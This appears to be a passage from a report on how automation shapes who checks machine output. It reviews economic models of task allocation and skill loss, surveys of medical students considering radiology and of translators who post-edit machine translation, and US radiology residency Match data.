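Some people mind checking much more than others, and an employer may not know who they are. Valenzuela-Stookey (2025), in *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information*, models a firm with two kinds of task. The firm knows how productive each worker is at both, but only the worker knows how burdensome she finds them. Pay is fixed, so the firm cannot offer more for the unpopular task. It also cannot push a worker's total burden above a limit, perhaps because she would burn out or leave.

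Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each check 10 drafts and answer 10 calls a day. A call is a burden of 1 for each of them, while a check is a burden of 0.25 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 2 for Carla. Their total daily burdens are therefore 12.5, 20 and 30, and the firm must not exceed these.

If the firm knew all this, it could give Ana 50 checks and no calls, which would burden her no more than her present work. But if it asked people whether they minded checking and gave 50 checks to those who said they didn't, Ana would have a reason to lie. The firm can instead let everyone choose between keeping the present mix and swapping all 10 checks for 9 more calls. Ben and Carla swap, because 19 calls burden them less than the mix. Ana keeps the mix, because her burden is 12.5 with it and would be 19 with calls alone. The firm learns something about their preferences from these choices, and nobody gains by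 pretending.

Valenzuela-Stookey proves that the firm can do no better than a two-step scheme. Workers first choose from a menu of assignments that keeps each worker exactly at her limit, and can then exchange one task for the other at rates the firm sets. Under a technical condition, the firm needs at most two rates. Some workers in the middle end up with both tasks, whereas a firm that knew everyone's preferences would almost always give each worker only one.

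In the example, the three workers now answer 48 calls in total, and Ana does 10 checks. Suppose a machine takes over those checks as well. The firm then has only calls to hand out, and since everyone prefers fewer calls, it has to give everyone the same number. Ana's limit is 12.5 calls, so the total falls to 37.5. Automating the checks makes it harder to get the calls answered because Ana was the only one willing to keep the checks, which had let the firm ask more of the others.

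The result is different if the workers have similar preferences. If a check is a burden of 0.9 to Ana, 1 to Ben and 1.1 to Carla, their limits are 19, 20 and 21. Each can take 19 calls, or 57 in total, so automating the checks frees them to answer more calls. Valenzuela-Stookey shows that automating one task always lowers the cost of doing a little more of the other when workers' preferences differ little, but can raise it when they differ a lot. If the burden of one task relative to the other is spread evenly across workers, the dividing line is where the highest relative burden is twice the lowest.

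A firm that can choose how much to automate would avoid the worst of these cases by leaving some checks with people. In some examples, the cost of the other task still rises when the firm automates only as much as is profitable, but Valenzuela-Stookey leaves open how general this is.

The main model holds the set of employed workers and their pay fixed, so it can help explain who is given which tasks but not who joins. An extension with competing firms leads to the same assignments, with everyone still employed. The model suggests that, among equally productive workers, checking will tend to go to those who mind it least. This may help motivation, but a worker's tolerance for checking does not show that they are good at it. Assigning tasks this way also matters less if pay is flexible, because a firm could then also attract willing checkers by offering a bonus for each check.

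### Skill that a rival can hire away

The regular manual practice that Bainbridge recommended reduces the employer's output now and brings benefits later, when the overseer may be working for someone else.

Suppose two firms each employ one overseer. A year of practice costs a firm $6,000 in lost output and makes the overseer worth $10,000 more the following year. Pay is the same everywhere, and after the first year each overseer is equally likely to work for either firm. A firm that provides practice therefore gets half the benefit on average, and its rival gets the other half.

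| | Rival provides practice | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm provides practice | +$4,000 | −$1,000 |
| Firm does not | +$5,000 | $0 |

Each firm is $1,000 better off if it does not provide practice, whatever its rival does. Neither firm therefore provides it, although each would gain $4,000 if both did. If the overseers could not leave, each firm would provide practice and keep the whole $4,000.

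The economist Gary Becker gave the classic analysis of this problem in 1962. If employers compete freely for skilled workers, the trained overseer's pay rises by the full $10,000 and the firm recovers nothing. But she then has a reason to pay for the practice herself, by accepting $6,000 less in the first year. This works only if she can afford the pay cut and employers can recognise the skill. Checking skill is often hard to see, and rivals will not bid for a skill they cannot see. The firm then keeps more of the benefit, but the overseer has less reason to pay for the practice.

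*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) applies the problem to workers who take over when AI fails. Its two-period model covers workers who are less productive than the AI when it works. The firm decides how much of the work to route through them (their "engagement"). Engagement lowers output while the AI works. When the AI fails, the worker does the task alone, and output depends on her skill.

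Engagement builds skill, and leaving the work to the AI erodes it. To stay at the same level, a worker needs engagement of

γ / (φπ + γ)

where γ is the rate of forgetting, φ is now the rate of learning, and π is the chance that the AI fails. With the rates from one of the paper's examples (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), the worker must take part in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 86% if it fails 10% of the time. More reliable AI gives her less practice at working alone, so the firm has to involve her more to preserve a skill it will need less often.

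If workers cannot leave, the firm involves the least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and only need to become skilled enough to be useful when the AI fails. If workers can choose between two firms that pay the same, they prefer the one that builds more skill, because skill will raise their future pay. Firms can therefore attract workers by involving them more. This gives firms a reason to favour workers whose skill is already close to the AI's, since involving them reduces output less and extra skill raises their pay more. Mobility between firms can thus shift practice from the least skilled workers to the most skilled.

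Whether mobility reduces the total amount of practice depends on how much workers care about training when they choose an employer. Singh and colleagues prove, for part of the skill range, that if workers respond only weakly to differences in training, firms provide no more practice than a firm whose workers cannot leave, and often less. If workers respond strongly, a firm's wish to attract them can outweigh the risk of losing them. In one worked case with two identical firms, one involves its workers fully and the other not at all. The second earns more per worker (7.732 against 7.465) because it later hires people the first has trained.

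The main results assume standard pay for a given skill, although Singh and colleagues report that they hold in numerical examples where firms can also offer bonuses. A more serious limit for oversight is that everyone in the model knows when the AI has failed, so the worker never has to notice an error. While the AI is running, her involvement only lowers output. The model therefore covers the skill of taking over, as when a driverless car stops and signals for help. If a worker's involvement also caught hidden errors, it would have an immediate benefit, and firms would have more reason to keep workers involved.

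### Novices who learn from weaker experts

The next generation of overseers also has to learn the work from someone. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) presents a model in which everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Novices start out identical, but experts differ in skill. Each expert who produces anything needs several novices for routine tasks, and each novice acquires exactly the skill of the expert they work for. This skill is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down and have to learn at work.

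When machines take over more routine tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. The best experts therefore train fewer people, and the novices they no longer hire go to less skilled experts who previously had none. Every novice still has a job and a mentor, but the mentors are less skilled on average. As a result, the next generation of experts is less skilled than it would otherwise have been, and so are the people it trains.

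In one of the paper's numerical examples, each active expert employs 1.7 novices before the new machines arrive and 1.2 afterwards. Since there are as many novices as experts, the top 59% of experts employ novices before and the top 83% do afterwards. Output rises by 68% at once, because machines do the routine tasks better and more experts are at work. But growth per period falls from about 30% to about 10%. After three periods, or thirty years if a period is ten years, output is slightly below what it would have been without the new machines, and it then falls further behind.

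Novices would gain from paying the best experts to train them. But Ide assumes that novices have no savings and cannot borrow against their future skill, because a lender could neither verify nor repossess it. The most they can offer is to work for free. Training from a top expert would be worth more to them than that, so top experts do not receive the full value of the training they provide and may automate too much. If people care enough about later generations' income, the loss from this automation outweighs the immediate gain in output.

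To detect this composition effect, researchers would need to know whom junior workers learn from as well as how many have jobs. The effect could also reverse if AI saves experts so much supervision time that they can run more projects. The best experts may then train more novices, and growth would rise. Long-run growth in the model also depends on there always being a few people, or at least ideas, far better than the rest. Ide does not discuss oversight, but if judging a machine's work takes tacit knowledge, the best people to learn it from would be the same experts who now take fewer novices.

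### Learning that no single firm pays for

In Ide's model, novices learn from the people they work with. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) instead assume that people learn from the tasks they do (*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, working paper, Becker Friedman Institute, University of Chicago). Workers gain skill faster when people, rather than machines, do more of the economy's tasks, and they eventually become managers. Managers use their skill and the same technology that automates tasks to create and maintain new tasks.

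Each firm automates a task if a machine does it more cheaply than a worker. The firm ignores the skill that the worker would have gained, because she can use it anywhere in the industry and one small firm has almost no effect on the supply of skilled managers. When all firms do this, they automate too much and invest too little in new tasks. Becker's solution, in which workers accept lower pay in return for the chance to learn more, does not help here because no single worker can offer enough to change what a firm automates.

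If workers have a lot to learn from their tasks, the economy can settle into either of two states under the same conditions. In the high-learning state, firms automate little, and skilled managers keep adding tasks from which new workers learn. Workers' pay is lower in this state, which gives firms less reason to replace them. In the low-learning state, firms automate a lot, workers learn little and there are fewer new tasks. Workers' lifetime welfare is lower in the low-learning state, while firms make about the same profit in both.

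In the high-learning state, cheaper technology helps managers create more tasks, so people learn faster, but in the low-learning state it mostly replaces workers. It can then push the economy into what Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap, in which machines do all the entry-level work and nobody learns on the job. A tax on all use of the technology could backfire, because it would also discourage managers from creating tasks. The best policy in the model is to tax profits from automation and subsidize spending on new tasks at the same rate.

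The case for intervention is weaker if firms are large enough to train their own future managers, or if the skill is useful only at the firm where people learned it, because the firm then keeps more of the benefit. When people have little to learn from their tasks, the model has only one possible outcome, so the trap disappears.

In the model, a worker learns only from tasks that people still do, so she learns nothing from checking a machine's work. If she learned as much by checking as by doing the task, partial automation would not slow her learning. Kessel and Wickens found that practice at watching did not carry over to steering, which suggests that she would learn less by checking, though following a moving display is very different from reviewing contracts or X-rays.

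## Surveys of medical students and translators

Like the people in the Roy model, medical students choose between jobs, but they have to guess what each job will be like in ten years. AI systems can now do some of a radiologist's reading of X-rays and scans, and a student who expects to spend her career checking a machine may prefer surgery. Translators face a similar choice each time a client offers them a machine's draft to correct. Researchers have asked both groups what they want to do and why, but none tested whether the people who avoid checking a machine's work would have been better at it.

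### Medical students from 2018 to 2020

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. In March 2018, Gong, Nugent and colleagues sent an anonymous online questionnaire to students at all 17 Canadian medical schools for *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (2019). Of the 322 who replied, 70 ranked radiology first and 133 ranked it in their top three. Among those 133, 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68% thought it would reduce demand for them.

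Gong and colleagues also asked students to rank radiology again without considering AI. The number who put it first rose from 70 to 84, according to Ridley's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?* The survey's best-known result, that AI put off one-sixth of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first, is therefore based on 14 people. Only one of the 84 had earlier expressed no interest in radiology, so most of the 14 seem to have moved it down their list without dropping it.

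A similar American survey found the same fraction. *Impact of artificial intelligence on US medical students' choice of radiology* (Reeder and Lee, 2022) compared students' rankings with and without the influence of AI, using 463 responses from 32 schools between February and April 2020. Radiology was the first choice of 21.4% without AI and 17.7% with it, a difference of about 17 people, or about 4% of all respondents. That is one in six of those who would have put radiology first, but Ridley's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* begins by applying the fraction to American medical students in general.

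The British figure is much higher, mainly because the question was different. Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*, asked students how far they agreed that AI made them less likely to consider a career in radiology. Of 484 students from 19 of the country's 34 medical schools, 49% agreed and 27% disagreed. But a student who had always wanted to be a paediatrician could also agree, and the question does not separate her from someone who gave up a plan to become a radiologist. The ranking questions were at least designed to make that distinction. The survey link went out through medical schools and social media, and Sit and colleagues report no response rate.

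Students interested in radiology were probably more likely than others to answer the North American surveys. About 22% of the Canadian respondents and 18% of the American ones ranked radiology first, far above the share of doctors who work in it. This matters less for the one-sixth figure, which covers only interested students, than for any estimate of how many students AI deters overall.

### More recent answers

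Canadian researchers have since surveyed 401 medical students and residents (doctors training in a specialty) and published the results in *Academic Radiology*. According to a summary by RT Medical, a Brazilian medical imaging company, 13% ranked radiology first, and only 2.5% of all respondents called AI "extremely influential" in their decision. Another 57% reported a slight or moderate influence. Among those interested in radiology, 33% said AI discouraged them and 13% said it encouraged them.

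In 2018, Gong and colleagues found that 49% of students whose first choice was radiology felt anxious about AI. The 33% in the newer survey is lower, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because a student can be anxious without being discouraged and the newer sample includes residents, who have already chosen a specialty. A clearer difference is that some people now say AI attracts them. An interview study, *Understanding Factors Motivating Trainees to Pursue a Career in Radiology*, also lists interest in AI and other new tools among the reasons for entering the field. If AI attracts some people and puts others off, the mix of entrants could change a great deal even if the total stays the same.

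Surveys elsewhere do not show a steady decline in worry either. *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* reports a survey of 281 students in Spain in early 2022. About 10% said AI's impact would change their choice of specialty, 34% said perhaps and 57% said no. Students who wanted to do radiology were more hesitant than the rest. In a recent Palestinian survey, *Factors associated with choosing diagnostic radiology as a future specialty*, 32% of students agreed that AI would replace radiologists within their lifetime. This is about the same as the 29% in Canada in 2018, though the Canadian figure covers only students interested in radiology.

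*Counting coins in the dark* (Seng, Breit and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the later surveys and has the most misleading headline figure. The researchers surveyed 1,184 students in Germany, Switzerland and Austria in January 2024, with a response rate of 1.7%, and report that AI discouraged 33% from a career in radiology. But they had asked "What factors do you believe influence medical students in avoiding a career in radiology?" and let students tick several answers. So the 33% is the share who thought AI put medical students off, and some of them may not have been worried themselves. Patient contact, which radiologists have little of, was ticked by 62%. Asked about AI's effect on radiology, 60% expected doctors and AI to complement each other.

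*Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* reports a survey of 101 students in São Paulo. Of the 26 who had once considered radiology, 11 (42%) had given up the idea because of AI. The 42% comes from a small group, and those 11 students were 11% of everyone surveyed.

### Are the students who avoid radiology different?

The effect on oversight quality depends on whether the students AI deters would have made better checkers than those who still apply. None of these surveys measured this. They did not compare the two groups' exam results or test how well they could find an abnormality on a scan.

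The evidence about technical interest is indirect. Pinto dos Santos and colleagues surveyed 263 students at three European medical schools, and 83% rejected the idea that AI would replace radiologists. According to *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, students who considered themselves tech-savvy were more likely than others to believe AI could make a definite diagnosis. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence-assisted medical imaging education*, a review that draws on the same survey, concludes that students with stronger technical backgrounds tend to worry less about AI. If students who worry less are also more likely to apply, future radiologists may be more interested in technology than past ones. That could help them understand how an AI system fails, but it does not mean they are better at reading scans.

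Knowledge of AI may also affect the choice. In Sit and colleagues' survey, the 45 students who had received some teaching on AI were more willing to consider radiology than the others. Sit and colleagues note that the teaching may have reassured them, or that students already interested in radiology may have looked for it. Reeder and Lee found that students who ranked radiology lower because of AI felt they understood the specialty less well. These students were also more likely to have heard about AI from radiologists and residents, so contact with people in the job does not always reassure students.

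The best evidence on motivation concerns people who had already chosen a specialty. *Resident Physicians' Perceptions of Diagnostic Radiology and the Declining Interest* (Kurowecki, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of residents at one academic centre in July and August 2017. Of those invited, 21.5% replied, including 20 in radiology and 132 in other specialties. Those who had applied to radiology were more likely to want a high income, to report good mentoring and to reject the idea that technology would replace radiologists. But they may have become more optimistic after committing to the field. Seng and colleagues found that students who could imagine becoming radiologists wanted to work fewer hours than those who could not. Both comparisons are between people who want to be radiologists and people who do not. Students who would have wanted to if not for AI are a different group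 and may have different motives.

If AI puts off only one in six candidates, even a large gap in ability between those who leave and those who stay would have a limited direct effect. The average ability of the remaining candidates would fall by one-sixth of that gap. For example, if those who left would have caught 86% of errors and those who stayed 80%, the average would drop from 81% to 80%. The effect would be larger if radiology departments then filled the empty places with much weaker candidates, and smaller or even reversed if AI attracted able people who would not otherwise have applied.

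### Translators who correct machines

In post-editing, a translator compares a machine's translation with the original and corrects whatever is wrong or reads badly. Clients began to ask for it more often after 2016, when Google switched to neural machine translation, which produces much more fluent text. Fluency makes some errors harder to notice, because a sentence can read well and still mean something different from the original. To find such an error, a post-editor needs much the same knowledge of both languages as someone translating from scratch. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies more strongly to translation than to medical transcription.

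In *Do translators use machine translation and if so, how?* (2022), Farrell reports an anonymous online survey of professional translators, run between July and October 2022. He sent the link to 99 professional associations, but few passed it on, so he also posted it on social media and a website for translators, which makes the response rate impossible to calculate. He received 452 responses. Translators who came through associations answered the main questions much like those who came through the internet.

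Farrell asked translators whether they accepted post-editing jobs and, separately, whether they used machine translation in their own work. The percentages below come from his counts.

| Years of experience | Never accept post-editing jobs | Often accept them | Use machine translation in their own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 29% | 23% | 69% |
| 13–19 | 45% | 9% | 68% |
| 20–28 | 50% | 14% | 72% |
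| 29–70 | 62% | 7% | 70% |

Experienced translators were much less likely to accept post-editing, but just as likely to use machine translation themselves. They seem to have objected to the job more than to the technology. Of those who used machine translation, only 19% always or usually had it translate a whole text and then corrected the result. Most used it to look up words and phrases, or to get ideas when they were stuck or unhappy with their own version. One translator described comparing a finished passage with the machine's version and sometimes adjusting their own, and said the machine "never takes the lead". Someone who works like this gets more practice at translating than a post-editor, who mostly makes corrections.

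Translators who never accepted post-editing jobs could give more than one reason. Nearly half said they refused them and 45% said the rates were too low, while others found the work unsatisfying or said it took as long as translating from scratch. But 29% had never been offered one, so part of the difference between experience groups may reflect which translators clients ask. Even among those who often accepted post-editing jobs, a third preferred to avoid them and only 16% actively looked for them.

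### Avoiding the task without leaving the profession

A British survey asked translators about both post-editing and leaving the profession. For the *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life Survey Report 2025*, Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues (2025) invited all 2,762 members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI) to take part between 15 August and 16 September 2024, and 17.9% responded. After removing incomplete answers, in-house translators and a few non-members, the researchers analysed 381 responses from freelancers, whose average age was 54.

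Translators' agreement with "I enjoy doing post-editing work" averaged 2.36 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. Three other questions measured willingness to take on such work. Fellows, the institute's most senior members, averaged 1.97, while Affiliates, its lowest grade, averaged 3.00. Willingness began to decline at about ten years of experience. It was also lower among translators who worked mostly for direct clients rather than through agencies.

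Of the respondents, 66% intended to keep working as translators for at least five years. This intention was not related to whether they were willing to do post-editing or enjoyed it. Translators who felt their careers were successful and who had more control over their work were more likely to intend to stay. Those who did more post-editing reported less control, lower wellbeing and a poorer match between their skills and their work. Post-editing may therefore indirectly encourage translators to leave by reducing their control, but translators with less control may also have to accept more post-editing because they cannot find other work.

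In *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026), ITI says translators are more likely to consider leaving when post-editing work comes with unclear rates and a lack of control. The survey links translators' control over their work in general to the intention to stay, but it does not show that better post-editing conditions would keep them in the profession.

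The two surveys are easy to reconcile if experienced translators can refuse post-editing and still find other work. In Farrell's sample, translators with up to 12 years of experience were a quarter of all respondents but 43% of those who often did post-editing. Those with 29 years or more were also a quarter of respondents, but only 13% of frequent post-editors. The people correcting machine translations can therefore be less experienced than translators as a whole even if nobody has left the occupation, and figures for the whole occupation would not show this.

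Sakamoto and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference, that people who entered the profession after 2016 were used to post-editing from the start. Some may have become translators because they did not mind it. Others may have accepted it because they had no established clients, and may refuse it once they have some. A single survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it does not follow the same translators as they gain experience.

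Experience is also only a rough guide to checking skill. In the ITI survey, translators with a degree in translation were more willing to post-edit than those without one, as were science specialists compared with humanities specialists. A trained newcomer who knows the subject may catch errors that a veteran in another field would miss. Neither Farrell nor Sakamoto and colleagues tested how well anyone post-edited, so their findings do not show whether less experienced post-editors leave more errors.

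Translators may eventually find it harder to avoid post-editing by taking other work. Sakamoto and colleagues asked respondents an open question about what affected their working lives. Of the 212 who answered, 78 mentioned a lack of work and 30 said they were considering a change of career, 13 of whom mentioned low rates or income. Just over a quarter of the whole sample felt fairly paid for their experience, and those who did more post-editing were less likely to feel so. *Love's labour's found*, a study of freelance translators in the UK, concludes that worsening job quality may soon bring many of them to a tipping point. If ordinary translation jobs disappear, experienced translators will have to choose between post-editing and leaving, and their attitude to post-editing may predict who leaves. Some respondents to the ITI survey were already considering work as language analysts for AI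 developers.

### What people say and what they do

Answers about the future are weaker evidence than answers about present behaviour. Farrell's translators reported whether they accepted post-editing jobs, which they could know from experience. Students asked to rank radiology as if AI did not matter had to imagine how their preferences would change. The question also suggests AI as a possible reason, so a student who had already decided against radiology because she wanted more contact with patients might mention AI anyway.

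People may also have a reason to misstate what they dislike, as in Valenzuela-Stookey's model. Translators who hope for better rates have some reason to stress their dislike of post-editing in a survey meant to inform the industry. Their answers can still help identify what might change their minds. Farrell found that some translators accepted post-editing only if the rate was acceptable, so better pay could bring some experienced translators back to checking. Those who find the work unsatisfying might want a different kind of job.

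People may also intend to leave for reasons that have little to do with automation. Sakamoto and colleagues asked whether people would keep working as translators for at least five years, and 29% of their respondents were 60 or older. Some of those who did not expect to stay may have been planning to retire. The survey covered members of the institute, so it would have missed most translators who had already left the profession. The 66% of respondents who intended to stay were only about 250 of the 2,762 members, and the plans of members who did not reply are largely unknown.

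Whether medical students enter the specialty they intend to also depends on the number of training places. If a department has ten places and sixty applicants, it could lose ten applicants and still fill every place, but the loss may change who fills them. To find out whether it does, researchers could record students' exam results and views on AI early in medical school, then follow the same students until they choose a specialty. They cannot do this with anonymous surveys. Records of residency applications show what students chose, but not their reasons.

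## Radiologists: workforce records

Some medical students told researchers that AI put them off radiology. The United States is the easiest place to check whether they acted on this, because one national system fills most residency posts there and publishes the results every year.

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He compared them to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he himself found the argument compelling. He now distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images and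 the advice to stop training people, which depended on many things outside Hinton's field. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis and that radiologists will work with AI.

### Residency posts since 2010

American doctors enter specialty training through the Match, which the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) runs each March. Applicants and training programmes rank each other, and an algorithm pairs them. The table covers diagnostic radiology and draws on NRMP's *Results and Data 2014 Main Residency Match* (2014) and the editions for 2018 and 2026. "MD students" are final-year students at American schools that award the MD, which is more common than the other American medical degree, the DO, awarded by osteopathic schools.

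| Year | Posts | Filled | Filled by MD students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,090 | 99.4% | 84.3% |
| 2011 | 1,123 | 96.3% | 79.1% |
| 2012 | 1,111 | 92.3% | 74.8% |
| 2013 | 1,126 | 94.4% | 73.3% |
| 2014 | 1,145 | 93.5% | 67.8% |
| 2015 | 1,132 | 86.7% | 57.1% |
| 2016 | 1,133 | 96.0% | 66.5% |
| 2017 | 1,053 | 98.5% | 70.3% |
| 2018 | 1,069 | 99.5% | 71.1% |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 98.4% | – |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 96.9% | – |
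| 2021 | 1,139 | 98.5% | – |
| 2022 | 1,129 | 99.9% | 69.6% |
| 2023 | 1,149 | 100% | 71.7% |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 99.7% | 68.5% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 98.4% | 66.9% |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 98.0% | 66.6% |

The figures for 2019 to 2021 come from APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors. Unlike the other rows, they include about 25 to 30 posts a year for doctors who have already done some residency training.

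The specialty's worst year was 2015, before Hinton spoke, and its decline had begun several years earlier. Chen and Heller (2014), in *How Competitive Is the Match for Radiology Residency?*, found that almost 7% of American final-year students preferred radiology in 2009, an all-time high, but only 4.8% did in 2013. The usual explanation is a poor job market, in which older radiologists put off retirement after the 2008 financial crisis and new ones struggled to find work.

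Radiology recovered just as predictions of its end became famous. Competition for posts increased sharply between 2016 and 2018, according to *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates* by Futela, Malhotra and colleagues (2026). Diagnostic radiology lost 80 posts in 2017, but this does not mean that hospitals took Hinton's advice, because separate programmes in interventional radiology, in which doctors use imaging to guide procedures, grew from 14 posts to 124 that year.

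The remark might have taken longer to have an effect, since medical school lasts four years. Students who started medical school the year after the remark reached the Match in 2021. Recruitment dipped slightly at about that time. In 2020, when surveys were finding that AI worried students, 35 posts stayed empty, around 3% of the total. But in 2022 and 2023 together, only one post stayed empty. According to NRMP's *Results and Data 2022 Main Residency Match* (2022), 911 MD students made diagnostic radiology their first choice and another 161 chose interventional radiology. Together they were 5.4% of the MD students in that year's Match, close to the 5.5% average that Chen and Heller found for 1991 to 2013.

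### Fewer applicants since 2023

The number of applicants is a better measure of whether people are being deterred from radiology than the share of posts filled. Most diagnostic programmes start in the second year after medical school, following a year of general clinical work. In 2014, 1,288 people applied to these programmes. The number rose to 1,520 in 2019, according to *2019 Match Data*, a discussion on a student forum, and to 2,014 in 2023. It then fell to 1,880 in 2024 and 1,759 in 2025, as Radiology Business reported in *Match Day 2025* (2025), and to 1,741 in 2026.

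The number of radiology applicants has fallen by 14% since 2023, while the number across all specialties has risen by 12%. AI is a plausible cause. Most people in the 2023 Match had applied before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the decline began with the next group. Francis Deng, a radiologist who analyses Match data, told Radiology Business that advances in language models that can interpret images had added to students' uncertainty.

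Deng's other explanation is that radiology had become too hard to get into. He estimated the chance of success by dividing the number of people who matched to any radiology programme by the number who applied to second-year diagnostic programmes. This gave 67% in 2023, 73% in 2024 and 81% in 2025. Students could see the risk in published figures. In 2022, 11.6% of MD students who ranked only diagnostic radiology failed to match, compared with 6.8% of all MD students who ranked only one specialty. For students at osteopathic schools, the figures were 23.6% and 8.2%.

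Deng guessed that the people who stayed away were mainly weaker candidates and those who would have used radiology as a backup. There were enough backup applicants to affect the total. In 2022, 199 of the 1,110 MD students who ranked a diagnostic programme put another specialty first. By comparison, the number of MD applicants to second-year programmes fell by only 125 between 2023 and 2026, from 1,175 to 1,050.

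The two explanations lead to different predictions for the next few years. If high competition was the cause, applicants should return once they notice that radiology is easier to enter, as Deng expected. If AI was the cause, they have no particular reason to return. The 2026 results are ambiguous. The success rate by Deng's method was 85%, which makes 2026 the easiest year yet in this series, and the number of MD applicants rose by 12, but the total number of applicants fell by another 18.

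Some reports of falling interest count applications instead of people. APDR reports that the average diagnostic programme received 947 applications in 2023 and 639 in 2026, a fall of a third. This happened because 15.5% fewer people applied and each sent about 20% fewer applications. APDR attributes the drop in applications per person to preference signalling, which lets applicants mark a limited number of programmes as favourites. Each radiology applicant now has six "gold" signals and nine "silver" ones, and 99% of applicants use them. Applicants who have used all their signals have less reason to apply to more programmes. Signalling may also discourage people from applying to radiology as a backup, because they would have to use signals on a specialty they don't prefer.

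APDR used the number of applicants and the growth in posts to predict that between 30 and 40 posts would stay empty in 2026, including those for doctors with earlier training. The actual number was 30. Part of the increase in empty posts reflects expansion, because diagnostic programmes offered 90 more posts in 2026 than in 2023.

### Were the new radiologists weaker?

The Match results offer only indirect evidence on whether AI has driven able people away from radiology, because they show what kind of medical school people attended but not their exam scores, class ranks or research records. MD students' share of diagnostic radiology posts fell from 71.1% in 2018 to 66.6% in 2026. Their share across all specialties fell further, from 59.2% to 48.5%, because the numbers of osteopathic students and foreign graduates grew. The type of school is also a crude measure of ability, since a foreign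 graduate may have practised radiology for years before applying.

Licensing exam scores are more informative, but the available figures cover only the earlier decline. NRMP published them in a separate series on applicants' qualifications, which includes *Charting Outcomes in the Match, 2014* (2014). The student forum discussion *New 2014 NRMP Charting Outcomes* gives average scores on Step 1, an exam students usually take about halfway through medical school.

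| Specialty | Average Step 1 score, 2011 | Average Step 1 score, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic radiology | 240 | 241 |
| Dermatology | 244 | 247 |
| Orthopaedic surgery | 240 | 245 |
| Internal medicine | 226 | 231 |
| Family medicine | 213 | 218 |

Radiology's average rose by one point while the averages in the other four specialties rose by three to five. Its lead over internal medicine shrank from 14 points to 10. So radiology probably lost some strong candidates, relative to other specialties, when its popularity fell before 2016. The loss was modest given that MD students' share of posts fell by more than ten percentage points over the same three years.

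Nobody can repeat this comparison for the decline since 2023, because Step 1 has been graded only pass or fail since January 2022. Scores on Step 2, a later exam, could be used instead, as could class rank or research output. Students in every specialty now list far more publications than they used to, so research output would be informative only when comparing radiology with other specialties.

Without such data, the number of successful applicants gives some indication. In 2023, 1,354 people matched to a radiology programme of any kind, and 1,475 did in 2026. Programmes took 121 more people from a pool of applicants that had shrunk by 273, so they probably accepted some candidates they would have rejected three years earlier. The decline in average quality would be small, and would come from the extra posts, if the missing 273 were mostly backup applicants with poor chances, but it would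 be larger if they included many of the strongest students. Even then, exam scores would only partly predict how well someone reads a scan after five or six years of training.

### Pay, vacancies and departures

AI could also have lowered existing radiologists' pay or persuaded them to leave, but their pay has risen. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Medscape survey that put the average at $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) gives a slightly earlier average of $520,000, 48% above the 2015 level. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the real increase was much smaller.

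Employers also have trouble finding radiologists. In May 2026 a recruitment site counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The shortage exists because demand has grown faster than the workforce. The number of active radiologists rose by about 10% over ten years, while caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025 alone. An ageing population, wider insurance coverage, and cheaper and faster scanning all contributed to the demand.

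These conditions make it unlikely that AI has eliminated many radiologists' jobs, but some radiologists may have left early because they expected it to or disliked working with it. Training programmes took in more than 10,000 people over ten years, much more than the workforce grew, so thousands of radiologists must have retired or left. The net figure contains no information about their ages, how well they read scans or why they left. Workload is an obvious alternative reason. Jeff Chang, who used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift and later co-founded an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that radiologists "get really, really burnt out" as the number of studies rises and the payment for each one falls.

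High pay gives good radiologists a reason to stay, but it mostly rewards reading more images, so it may not retain the people who are best at catching a machine's errors.

### Expected automation and actual automation

The workforce records so far mainly show what happens when people expect automation, since radiologists still read most images. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Mousa describes malpractice policies that exclude diagnoses made by software alone. American regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models by the time she wrote, but most detected a single condition in one type of image, and just under half of radiologists used AI at all, according to a 2024 estimate.

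Reading scans is also only part of the job. In a study of staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012, it took up 36% of their time. They spent the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. Radiologists who now read scans remotely presumably spend a much larger share of their time reading. If AI took over most of the reading, hospital radiologists would still have a job, but it might suit different people. Some who chose the specialty because they liked studying images alone might leave, while the job might attract doctors who had avoided it for its lack of patient contact. The Match data cannot show this sorting yet because the job has not changed enough.

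### When AI decides how many people read a scan

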